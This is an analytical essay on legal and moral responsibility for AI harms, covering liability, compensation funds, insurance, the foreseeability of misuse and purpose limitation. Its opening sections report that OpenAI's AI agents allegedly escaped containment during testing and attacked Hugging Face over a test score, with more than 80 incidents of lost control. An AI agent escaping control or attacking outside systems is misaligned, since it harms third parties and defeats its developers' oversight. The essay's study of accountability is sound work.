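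Removing protections is not careless in itself, because a company has to test a model without them to learn what it can do. But it makes secure containment and close monitoring more important. If California proves what it alleges about the earlier escapes, OpenAI's position is like the drunk driver's, and there is no responsibility gap, because someone there could have fixed the containment or postponed the test. It might still be hard to say which employee deserves the blame, but that is the older problem of many hands, which has little to do with machine learning.

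Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. Only the incidents from before the attack bear on what the company could have foreseen. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the company's reply that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it weakens the argument that the danger was unforeseeable.

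Other plaintiffs also deny that the attack was unforeseeable. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports a nonprofit law group's claim that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat a system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. If he is right, jurors judging in hindsight will blame companies for some harms for which no one can fairly be blamed.

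California is also suing OpenAI over its duty to explain the incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them and had responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI says its effort to understand the problem has been extensive and transparent, and it did give METR access. A company can owe the public this kind of explanation whether or not it was careless.

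The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from them, and fine the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC $2,500 each per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. A court could instead count, for example, the number of misleading statements, but the ordered changes and losing the profits are probably the more serious threat.

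### Two legal rules against blaming the machine

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on who is acting when an AI agent visits a website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet browser, whose assistant can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of Amazon's online store, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A lower court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case went on.

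The Ninth Circuit lifted that order. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains why the court treated the user, not Perplexity, as the one accessing Amazon's computers. The assistant sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The result might differ for a product whose servers contacted Amazon directly.

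In its narrow ruling, the court said it was not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including claims for injury. McCarthy (2026) welcomes the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, but Eric Goldman, commenting on the same page, asks where it leaves users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead. The court itself was reluctant to read the Act in a way that could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges.

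The ruling rejects the idea that a machine can be the one who acts, but it does not guarantee that a person will be responsible. At Hugging Face, no user was giving directions. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, reports a general consensus that prosecutors probably cannot use the Act against OpenAI, partly because it requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. If that is correct, this criminal law leaves a gap in punishment, as Matthias would have predicted, but California's lawsuit shows that other laws may still apply.

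The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed a plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, mentions errors by self-driving cars, diagnostic tools and home security systems. Because the law covers those who modify or use a system, neither a hospital in California nor Nabla could defend itself by saying that Whisper invented a sentence on its own.

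But the law still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for its losses in a California court. The agents' autonomy alone would not be a defence, but OpenAI could argue that no reasonable company would have expected agents to attack an outside firm over a test score. The law therefore rules out the part of Matthias's argument about control and leaves the part about knowledge for the court to decide. It also does not make anyone liable without fault, so an injured person who has to prove carelessness still gets no compensation if every defendant took reasonable care.

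### Paying from a fund

One remedy is a fund that pays injured people regardless of fault. The usual model is the American scheme for vaccine injuries, which Congress created in 1986 after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. People whose injury is on an official list and began within the listed time after the injection do not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. In return, the law protects manufacturers from most lawsuits. Hilbert, who denies that there is a responsibility gap, also recommends borrowing from vaccine regulation, so a person can support such reforms without accepting Matthias's argument.

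A levy on developers' revenue could finance a fund for AI, but a flat levy gives each developer too little reason to be careful. Suppose two developers have equal revenue and share the cost of the fund equally. Developer A's systems cause $80 million of harm a year and developer B's cause $20 million. A could halve the harm it causes by spending $25 million a year. The table shows what A would pay, in millions of dollars.

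| How the fund charges developers | A's cost without the precaution | A's cost with the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100 ÷ 2 = 50 | 60 ÷ 2 + 25 = 55 |
| Each pays for the harm its own systems cause | 80 | 40 + 25 = 65 |

The precaution costs $25 million and prevents $40 million of harm, so A ought to take it. But if A and B pay equal shares, A saves only $20 million and is better off doing nothing. With ten developers paying equal shares, A would save only $4 million. The vaccine tax has the same defect, since a maker pays no more per dose if its product injures more people. Regulators make up for much of this by testing vaccines before sale, but most AI systems face nothing as strict.

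Charging each developer for the harm its own systems cause restores the incentive, but it requires identifying whose system was involved. That is easy when someone has been using ChatGPT and very hard when an anonymous app has made a fake nude image from a woman's photograph. Someone certainly deserves blame in her case, but she cannot find him. The fund could still pay her, as many countries compensate people hit by drivers who flee.

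A levy on developers alone would also exempt those who adopt new uses. A clinic that bought an untested tool would pay nothing towards the fund, however many errors it let through. The levy could cover deployers as well, at a higher rate for uses such as medicine and hiring.

Deciding which injuries count would also be difficult. The vaccine list works because doctors can link a few conditions to an injection if they appear within a set number of days. Wrong diagnoses and suicides happened long before chatbots, so no similar list could pick out the ones a chatbot caused. Claimants would still have to argue about causation, which is often the most painful and expensive part of a lawsuit.

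### Compulsory insurance

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund to pay for damage that no policy covered. Developers or deployers would finance such a scheme through premiums. As with the insurance Weil proposes, careless customers would pay more, and an insurer could demand changes before selling a policy. An insurer that had learned of earlier escapes at OpenAI might have insisted on better monitoring before covering another test. To keep customers careful after they buy a policy, the insurer can make them pay the first part of every claim.

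However, ordinary liability insurance pays only if the customer is legally liable. If the law requires fault and nobody was at fault, the insurer pays nothing. Compulsory insurance therefore fills Matthias's gap only if the law also imposes strict liability, or if the policy pays the injured person directly regardless of fault, as some American states require for motorists' medical costs.

The nuclear industry combines insurance with liability that does not depend on fault. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large American plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to roughly $158 million for each reactor, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about costs above that total, so the public carries the risk of the worst accidents. After a serious release of radiation, the operator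 gives up the defence that it was not at fault. In 2024 Cristian Trout, who studies insurance for AI, proposed a system based on the nuclear one, in which developers of the most advanced models would have strict but limited liability for catastrophes and would have to carry insurance.

Sharing the cost of an accident among nuclear operators affects their incentives in two ways. The company that has the accident pays only about a hundredth of the shared part, which weakens its reason to take care. But each company also has a reason to worry about the others' plants, because it shares the cost of their accidents. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute that inspects their plants and compares their safety. If five AI developers shared losses equally, each would pay a fifth of the shared cost of any accident and so have a stronger reason to inspect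 the others. However, they compete fiercely, and might refuse to show one another how they train and test their models.

Once a loss is certain to exceed the limit on liability, the industry pays nothing more for making it worse. If the limit were $16 billion, a developer would have no financial reason to prefer a $20 billion disaster to a $2 trillion one.

Both remedies could also let off companies that deserve blame, if injured people had to give up their right to sue in exchange for quick payment. That exchange makes more sense for vaccines, which regulators have tested, than for a chatbot whose maker may have ignored its own warnings. It would be better for the fund or insurer to pay the injured person first and then recover the money from anyone who had been careless. The injured person would then not have to wait years for a court to decide whether anyone was to blame.

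## Whether developers can foresee new uses

A developer can fairly be blamed for a harmful new use only if it could have foreseen that use. Don Ihde, who named the designer fallacy, thought that designers mostly cannot foresee new uses. In *Technology and Prognostic Predicaments* (1999), he argues that technologies "virtually always exceed or veer away from 'intended' design". One of his reasons is that any object has more possible uses than its design can determine. A hammer can become a paperweight, a murder weapon or a work of art. His other reason is the historical record. His university introduced email for memoranda and soon had chain letters and viruses. In Philadelphia, automatic alarms made 157,000 calls to the police over three years, of which only 3,000 were real, and the false alarms took up the working time of 58 officers.

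When a court considers foresight, it asks whether the particular use that hurt somebody was foreseeable. No list of a hammer's uses will be complete, but anyone could have foreseen that someone would use one for murder. The argument about hammers therefore doesn't show that a particular harmful use is unforeseeable.

Ihde's historical cases are also mixed on whether harm can be foreseen. In the early days of X-rays, some images took more than an hour of exposure, and by 1911 doctors had documented burns, cancers and deaths. At a radiologists' meeting in 1920, almost everyone at the table was missing at least one hand and could not cut the chicken they were served. Ihde counts these injuries as an unpredicted side effect, but he also writes that people noticed the skin burns very early and knew that lead stopped the rays, and that shields for technicians were still slow to arrive. So for much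 of that time, technicians suffered from a danger that people knew about and did little to reduce.

Ihde still sees some value in forecasting. He advises developers to investigate the first signs of harm at once and to test a technology on different kinds of non-experts. He thinks they will then know what "parameters" to expect, but not the "particulars". Much of the later evidence fits this distinction.

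### Not foreseen, or not looked for

*Unintended by Design*, by Nassim Parvin and Anne Pollock, describes a conversation in which an enthusiast says that "smart city" traffic control will clear the road for ambulances. His colleague asks about mass surveillance, hacking, and the long wait patients will face at the hospital. He closes the subject by replying that there are always unintended consequences, although he can foresee these because she has just told him about them.

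The phrase "unintended consequences" comes from Robert Merton's 1936 article, which was about "unanticipated" consequences. He gave three reasons why people miss them: ignorance, error, and wanting the immediate result so much that they consider no other. Parvin and Pollock argue that writers who replaced "unanticipated" with "unintended" overlooked cases where people expect harm and go ahead anyway. Calling a predictable harm unintended can let specialists treat it as someone else's responsibility.

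The conversation combines several that the two had over the years, so it cannot show how common the attitude is. Raising worries is also easier than being right about them. A critic who names twenty dangers will probably be right about a few, but a developer cannot act on all twenty.

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI. All 20 said it was important to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work produce some. None looked for such consequences in advance as a regular part of their research, but they did when a funder, an ethics board or a conference asked them to. Ten said they spent too little time on it, and four said they spent none.

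Some uses did surprise researchers. One put a prototype online, expecting the usual handful of visitors, and the public sent it more than a million inputs meant to trip it up. Other uses seem less surprising. A researcher whose computer-vision project made spying easier for the US National Security Agency said that this was "kind of why they were funding us". Several researchers relied on their university's ethics board to catch problems, although under American rules these boards should protect study participants and not review a study's effects on society.

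Twenty interviews with academics cannot establish what a company with a safety team does. But if most researchers never look for unintended uses, their failure to foresee one is poor evidence that nobody could have. One student told Do and colleagues that his adviser had turned down a project after foreseeing harmful uses for it, so experience evidently helps.

### What developers write down

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to write a statement of their work's possible effects on society, good and bad. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted the contents of 300 statements, randomly sampled from the 1,899 accepted papers, into themes.

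The most common theme was efficiency, which appeared in 30% of the statements, though many authors who mentioned it did not explain how a faster method would affect anyone. Bias or fairness came up in 24%, privacy in 19%, and jobs in 6%. In 9%, authors wrote that their work had no foreseeable consequences, or no negative ones, because it was theoretical. In another 10%, they described their work as theoretical but still named possible consequences. Some authors added a single sentence at the end saying that a malicious person or an army might misuse the method.

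The 6% who discussed the media mostly worried about misinformation, including fake images and video made to deceive the public. They were right that people would misuse image generators, but in the cases described earlier, from the add-ons on Civitai to the bikini pictures made with Grok, most of the victims were women whom someone wanted to see undressed. Researchers could have known about this abuse too, because it had been in the news since 2017.

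Most authors put little work into these statements. The organisers said a typical statement ran to about 100 words, and in a survey of 50 researchers, most reported spending under two hours on theirs. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) later compiled nearly all the statements from that year into a dataset, which could be used to check them against what happened next. The conference has since moved to a checklist.

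The people who publish models also write warnings. In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) collected 2,347 documents that accompany models on GitHub and Hugging Face. They searched for words related to ethics and found 977 documents, though their spot checks suggest that about a third were false alarms. Many of the rest were word-for-word duplicates. After setting those aside, the researchers read 265 documents closely.

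Of those 265, 27% named uses that the model was not meant for, and 21% named malicious uses. About half of the remarks on unsuitable uses concerned critical tasks. For example, the maker of a model that guesses personality from writing says that nobody should use it for decisions about jobs, education or legal matters. That forecast is specific and sensible, but most of the advice was vaguer. A third of the suggestions for reducing risk amounted to little more than being aware of the dangers, passing on a warning or taking appropriate measures, and 21 documents contained the same stock sentence about bias.

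These figures describe documents that already discuss ethics, so the share among all models must be lower. Gao and colleagues also did not check whether anyone used the models in the ways the documents warned against. A list of unsuitable uses is still evidence that the developer expected them, as OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm is evidence that it expected that use. A developer whose document says only that the model "may be misused" has not foreseen any particular misuse or warned anyone about one.

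### A forecast and its results

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language model GPT-3. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and, from its programming model Codex, malicious software. Over two years, it stopped hundreds of people who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the acting out of racist fantasies. OpenAI wrote that it had either not anticipated such uses or not expected them to be so common. It did not specify which uses it had failed to anticipate and which it had expected to be rarer.

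OpenAI foresaw that people might use GPT-3 for propaganda but misjudged the form it would take. Propaganda campaigns run by hand had produced long articles, so OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output. A trial then showed that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the bigger danger.

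Four years later the original forecast looks better. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware or similar tools. AI is also being used for political deception. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the centre's local staff apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for.

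Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and weapons. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware until it escaped detection. OpenAI's 2022 post contains nothing this specific, but "people will use our programming model to make malware" is broad enough to include this case.

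Distillation, another of the seven areas, is a better example of a use that developers might not have foreseen. It means using one model's answers to train another model or to copy the first. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported that people had been manipulating its models into revealing the private reasoning behind their answers. The 2022 post does not mention this danger. But researchers had shown in 2016 that outsiders could copy simpler commercial models by sending them questions, so an expert would probably not have been very surprised.

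Fraud follows the same pattern. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) says that most of the scammers the company banned were fitting AI into schemes they already had, mainly by using ChatGPT to translate and write messages. Some made more unusual requests, for help with office work. A scam centre, probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory beds, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mentions users in Cambodia who asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". No developer would have listed assigning beds as a misuse, and foreseeing it would not have helped, because the developer could hardly have refused such an ordinary request.

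Some unplanned uses do good. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. Developers who searched only for harmful uses would miss many beneficial ones that they ought to protect.

None of these reports can show what share of misuse a developer foresees. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them for being notable or new. Companies also tend to find what they look for. OpenAI built its first detection systems around the misuse it expected, so it is more telling that so much of what it found was something else. Both companies also decide what to publish, so they might leave out embarrassing failures of foresight.

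### Asking a language model for a list

If researchers rarely try to foresee new uses because it takes time and they lack a method, a language model might do some of the work for them. Several groups have tested this.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues built a tool called AHA! in 2023. It combined the people an AI system might affect with ways the system could go wrong, and turned each combination into a short story with the harm left out. Crowd workers and GPT-3 then filled in the harm. They described 4,113 possible harms for five imagined systems, and their combined set was more varied than what either produced alone. Nine responsible-AI professionals told the researchers that the tool had turned up harms they would not have thought of.

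ExploreGen, a 2024 tool by Viviane Herdel and colleagues, lists uses as well as risks. When the researchers tried it on face recognition, 25 people who work with AI judged the uses it listed realistic, though many were new to them. They also agreed with 94.5% of its risk classifications under the EU's AI Act. In a 2024 study of another tool, Farsight, 42 people who build AI applications became better at spotting harms on their own after using it.

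The trials measured whether the lists were varied, realistic or helpful, but did not track which uses later caught on. A varied, realistic and helpful list can still be a poor forecast. Suppose that a tool lists 500 uses of a new model, and that 25 harmful uses later become common, of which 20 are on the list. The tool has caught 80% of the harmful uses, but those 20 are only 4% of its list. A developer with time to test 50 items, chosen at random, would on average test two of the 20. To be much use, the tool would also have to identify which uses are likely.

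Easily generated lists of possible uses could also create a legal problem. After a client is hurt, a lawyer could run the tool, find the harmful use at number 387, and argue that any reasonable developer would have found it. That argument would be unfair if the list gave the use no more weight than the hundreds that never happened, but much stronger if the tool had ranked it third.

### What people use chatbots for

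*How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, is the largest published study of ChatGPT. The authors, several of them at OpenAI, used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, without any person reading them. By June 2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. Nearly four fifths of use was for practical advice, looking things up or writing. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play.

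Anthropic's figures are similar. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) reports that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were "affective", meaning that people came for emotional or psychological reasons, such as wanting advice about a partner. Companionship and role play made up less than 0.5%. Anthropic says that Claude "is not designed for emotional support and connection", so by its own account these uses are unintended. A later Anthropic study of a million conversations, summarised in the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, found that about 6% sought personal advice, and more than a quarter of those were about health. The two studies counted different things, so the higher figure does not show that emotional use doubled.

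The low percentages that companies sometimes cite as reassurance still represent large numbers of messages and conversations. ChatGPT handled about 18 billion messages a week in the summer of 2025, and 1.9% of that is some 340 million. Anthropic's sample of about 4.5 million conversations would have contained roughly 130,000 affective ones. The ChatGPT study also left out anyone who had given an age under 18, so it doesn't show how teenagers were using the product.

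Developers had good reason to expect emotional use of chatbots. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. In its safety document for GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, OpenAI reported that some testers spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and warned that users might come to rely on it emotionally.

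It was harder to foresee how people would come to use chatbots for companionship. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding that in longer conversations, counselling or coaching would "occasionally morph into companionship", although the person had not sought it. A developer that tested its chatbot with short, separate questions would not have seen this.

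### "Someone will" and "this person will"

Whether a use was foreseeable depends on how one describes it, as in the case of the scented candle. The table gives four descriptions of an invented case in which a boy starts using a chatbot for homework and ends up confiding suicidal thoughts to it.

| Description | Could the developer have expected it before release? | What could it have done with the knowledge? |
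|---|---|---|
| People will use the chatbot in ways nobody planned | Certainly | Nothing in particular |
| Some people will come to it for emotional support | Yes | Test how it responds to people in distress |
| Some teenagers will drift from homework to confiding suicidal thoughts over many weeks | Probably, if it had studied long conversations or earlier complaints | Test long conversations; treat young users differently |
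| This boy will do so this spring | No | Nothing until his messages arrive |

Whether a developer can foresee such a crisis also depends on how many users it has. If each user has a chance p of ending up in one in a given year, and users are independent, the chance that at least one of N users will is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, a student project with 1,000 users has a 0.1% chance of seeing a case that year, and its maker could honestly be surprised by one. A company with a million users has a 63% chance. A company with 700 million users should expect about 700 cases a year, and its chance of seeing none is effectively zero. Each user's risk is still one in a million, so the large company can truthfully say that it could not have predicted a particular case, but it could have predicted that there would be about 700.

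Both sides in a lawsuit will pick the description that suits them, as the widow and OpenAI did over the Florida State University shooting. An impartial judge needs a reason to prefer one.

British judges worked out a test for foreseeability in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the House of Lords held that it was enough that anyone could have predicted a child would play with a lamp and get burned. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a lid fell into a vat of very hot liquid at a factory, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted over a worker. The employer was not liable, because nobody knew at the time that heat would make the lid's material react in that way.

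These decisions suggest using the most specific description that the defendant could have known in time and that would have pointed to a precaution. In *Hughes* that description is "a child may burn himself on an unguarded lamp", and the precaution is to leave someone on watch. For the boy with the chatbot, it is the one in the third row of the table. The description in the first row doesn't point to a precaution, and nobody could have known the one in the last row in time.

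Hindsight can make the right precaution look obvious, so here too a court should insist on evidence from before the harm. Some evidence about chatbots and teenagers existed by October 2024, when a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Her claims were then only allegations, but they gave any company with a popular chatbot reason to check its own. Anthropic's finding about drift came out in June 2025, so it cannot show what anyone should have known in 2024.

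Ethicists have reason to use the same description, because people usually deserve blame for what they failed to do, and they can take precautions only against kinds of danger they could have thought of. The exception is a duty to help a particular boy, which depends on what the company knew about him, as does the duty to warn in the Florida case.

### What a developer learns after release

The last row of the table changes once the boy's messages arrive. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can examine what people type, and large companies do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that looks for and investigates suspicious activity, bans accounts and uses what it learns to improve the safeguards. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that when ChatGPT detects a plan to hurt others, OpenAI sends the conversation to human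 reviewers, who can tell the police. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations.

Monitoring also lets developers measure how often a use occurs instead of guessing. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in any given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them, and many had presumably been in danger before they opened it. But from then on, this use was clearly foreseeable.

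A use that nobody could have expected at release may be well known to the developer six months later. A developer that serves its model online can still change it then, so it makes sense to judge the developer by what it knew when the harm occurred as well as what it knew at release.

It is less clear what counts as knowing. If software flags a message and no employee reads it, OpenAI has a record of the danger, but nobody there has thought about it. Staff could not closely read every flagged conversation from 1.2 million people a week. It seems harsh to treat each flag as knowledge that creates a duty to rescue a particular person, but fair to treat the flags as knowledge when judging the product's design, because for that the company needs only the total, which one employee can read.

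Even a careful reader cannot always tell whether a request is abusive, because some requests are innocent or abusive depending on who is asking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls these a "gray zone". Monitoring can also be slow. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* reports that a program called AkiraBot used an OpenAI model to write advertisements for shady marketing services. It ran for four months before an outside security firm told OpenAI about it. OpenAI had not noticed the program, although it had been writing about spam for years by then.

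A developer can know about a use without telling anyone outside the company. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reported that OpenAI had suspended the accounts involved but had not informed the authorities, as the law did not require it to. Families, competitors and regulators may therefore still believe a danger is hypothetical after the developer has counted actual cases.

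Judges can ask what a company would have learned from reasonable monitoring, so that it isn't rewarded for never searching its logs. The law already treats a shopkeeper who never checks the floor for spills this way. Monitoring does reduce users' privacy, because a person, or at least a program, has to look at what they thought was private. Counting kinds of conversation without anyone reading them, as Chatterji and colleagues did, intrudes less and is enough to show which uses are growing.

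A developer that publishes its model's weights has no record of users' conversations to count, but it can look at what people post publicly, such as the model add-ons on Civitai.

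## Whether new uses can be prevented, and by whom

A developer that foresees a harmful use can be blamed for it only if the developer had some way to prevent it. People can try to stop a new use when someone shares the data, trains a model, releases it, hosts it (by running it for other people or carrying its files on a website) or puts it to use. Those who act early have few people to deal with but know little about how the data or model will be used. More is known later, but by then the harm has often happened.

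| Point | Who can act | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Whoever collected the data | Limit who receives them and for what | Copies circulate even after a withdrawal |
| Training | The developer | Leave out dangerous material; train the model to refuse some requests | The same skill often has good uses |
| Release | The developer | Keep the weights private, or attach a licence | Nobody can recall published weights |
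| Hosting | The company that runs the model, or the site that carries its files | Refuse requests, close accounts, delete files | Users can go elsewhere |
| Use | Employers, regulators, courts | Forbid the use and punish it | Punishment comes after the harm |

Some researchers have tried to prevent new uses by altering the data. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) describes a way of recoding data so that only one chosen model can use them. This restricts which model can use the data, but not how people use the model's answers, so a company that received a hospital's scans could still use those answers to set insurance premiums.

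### Tying a model to its purpose

The law could restrict what people do with a trained model. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose extending the European rule of purpose limitation, which covers personal data, to trained models.

In Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's main example, researchers at a university hospital train a model to detect depression from recordings of patients' speech. The patients volunteer their recordings and medical records to improve psychiatric care, and the researchers anonymise the data. An insurer then buys the model and runs it on calls to its hotline, or another company uses it to assess job interviews. Data the patients gave to help people with depression can then be used to keep such people out of work. heise online's *AI models*, an interview with Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, mentions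 a real company that offers to recognise depressed job applicants by their voices.

The new use can also make the model much less reliable. Suppose it detects 80% of people with depression and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic, half of whom are depressed, it flags 500 people and is right about 400 of them. Among 1,000 job applicants, 50 of whom are depressed, it flags 230 and is right about only 40. An employer who rejected everyone flagged would turn away 190 people who are not depressed and 40 who are but might have done the job well.

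Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. Under the first, people may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. This would stop the hospital from selling its detector to the insurer. The second rule covers the case where the hospital shares the anonymised recordings and the insurer trains its own model. Anyone who trains a model on a dataset would have to prove the collector's purpose and keep to it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data, has shared anonymised data with insurance companies.

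#### The gap in existing law

As Biega and Finck explain, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to process the data in a way incompatible with those purposes. This protects the patients' recordings while the patients can still be identified, and it protects a job applicant when a company runs the detector on her voice. But the model trained on the recordings may count as anonymous data, which the GDPR does not cover, and the rule would then not stop anyone from selling it for any purpose.

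The protection at the last stage is weak because an applicant who refuses to be analysed may lose her chance of the job. The patients' rights do not help her either, since her data was not used to train the model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore think individual consent is the wrong tool. A patient's decision to share a recording also affects everyone whose voice the model could later analyse.

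The gap may be somewhat narrower than they suggest. European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so the GDPR may cover some models directly.

Their criticism of the AI Act is based on the early 2024 draft, but most of it still applies. The Act regulates systems that companies sell or use for particular purposes, and does not treat the transfer of a model to someone with a different purpose as a risk in itself. A vendor that turned the depression detector into a hiring tool would take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system once those duties apply, but none of them would require the new purpose to be compatible with the one the patients had in mind. The Act also bans emotion recognition at work, though it is doubtful whether depression, a medical condition, counts as an emotion.

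Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also object to the Act's exemptions for open models, which they think encourage developers to publish weights to avoid the cost of compliance. Their example is Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, just as negotiators were announcing the exemption. The example is weak evidence, since Mistral had already published an open model in September.

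#### The duties and who would enforce them

Anyone who trained or reused a model would have two initial duties. One is to find out what the training data were for and check that the model's purpose fits. The other is to assess what else people might do with the model, including uses the developer does not intend.

If the assessment found a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, the developer would have to register the model with a central authority, which would list it in a public database. The developer would then need permission to publish the model's weights. The authority could instead require "hosted access", meaning that the developer runs the model itself and gives access only to users with suitable purposes. Outside researchers could still examine the model for dangers. If the developer published the weights, it would have to publish its risk assessment with them.

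Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest that the European Commission's AI Office act as supervisor, using the database the AI Act already requires for high-risk systems. Mühlhoff told heise online that 4% of a company's annual turnover is a sensible benchmark for fines, provided somebody enforces them. Ruschemeier added that models are much easier to regulate than datasets, because few organisations have the equipment to build a powerful model.

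Adapting a model takes less computing power than building one. A hobbyist can make an add-on for an image generator on a home computer, so an authority that watched only large developers would miss many of the people who create new uses.

### Objections to purpose limitation for models

ChatGPT has no obvious purpose, unlike a depression detector. The law firm Cripps told Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that purpose limitation is extremely important but can't be applied in the traditional way to generative AI, which responds to unpredictable requests on an enormous scale. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, told the ICO that developers first train a core model, and begin further training for a particular task only when some organisation has specified the task. Other respondents asked how a developer could monitor the use of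 open products at all, according to the ICO's *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's reply is mostly procedural. They expect very large models to be registered because such models allow so many high-risk uses. But registration does not give a model a purpose. If OpenAI registered ChatGPT for "helping people with questions and tasks", the entry would permit nearly any use, including CV screening.

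A stricter reading, which confined models to the original purposes of their data, could forbid most of today's general models, because people did not write web pages to train chatbots. Ruschemeier accepts something close to this. She thinks large companies should train only on data whose origin they can prove, though she is not hopeful that they will. The think tank's distinction suggests a more workable rule, in which the duty to state a purpose would begin when somebody adapts a general model to a task. This rule would cover a vendor that fine-tuned a chatbot to screen CVs. It would cover a vendor that merely wrote standing instructions for the chatbot only if those also counted as adaptation.

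Through overlearning, a network trained only to label gender also learns features that help to identify race, so a regulator could not make a model safe by approving a list of attributes it may predict. The proposed rule does not need such a list, because it restricts what people do with the model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would also forbid an insurer from building the depression detector into a larger calculation, even if no depression score ever appeared. But this would be very hard to catch, because an inspector who saw only the final premium could not tell that the detector had contributed to it.

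The objection about research may be the most practical. Suppose a second hospital wants to use the depression recordings to look for early signs of Parkinson's disease. The patients did not volunteer for that, and the rule for models, read literally, would forbid it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier do not seem to want this result. They want models and anonymised data from research to "stay within the purpose of research", and the GDPR generally treats research as compatible with the original purpose. On that reading, the Parkinson's study could go ahead, but the insurer still could not have the model.

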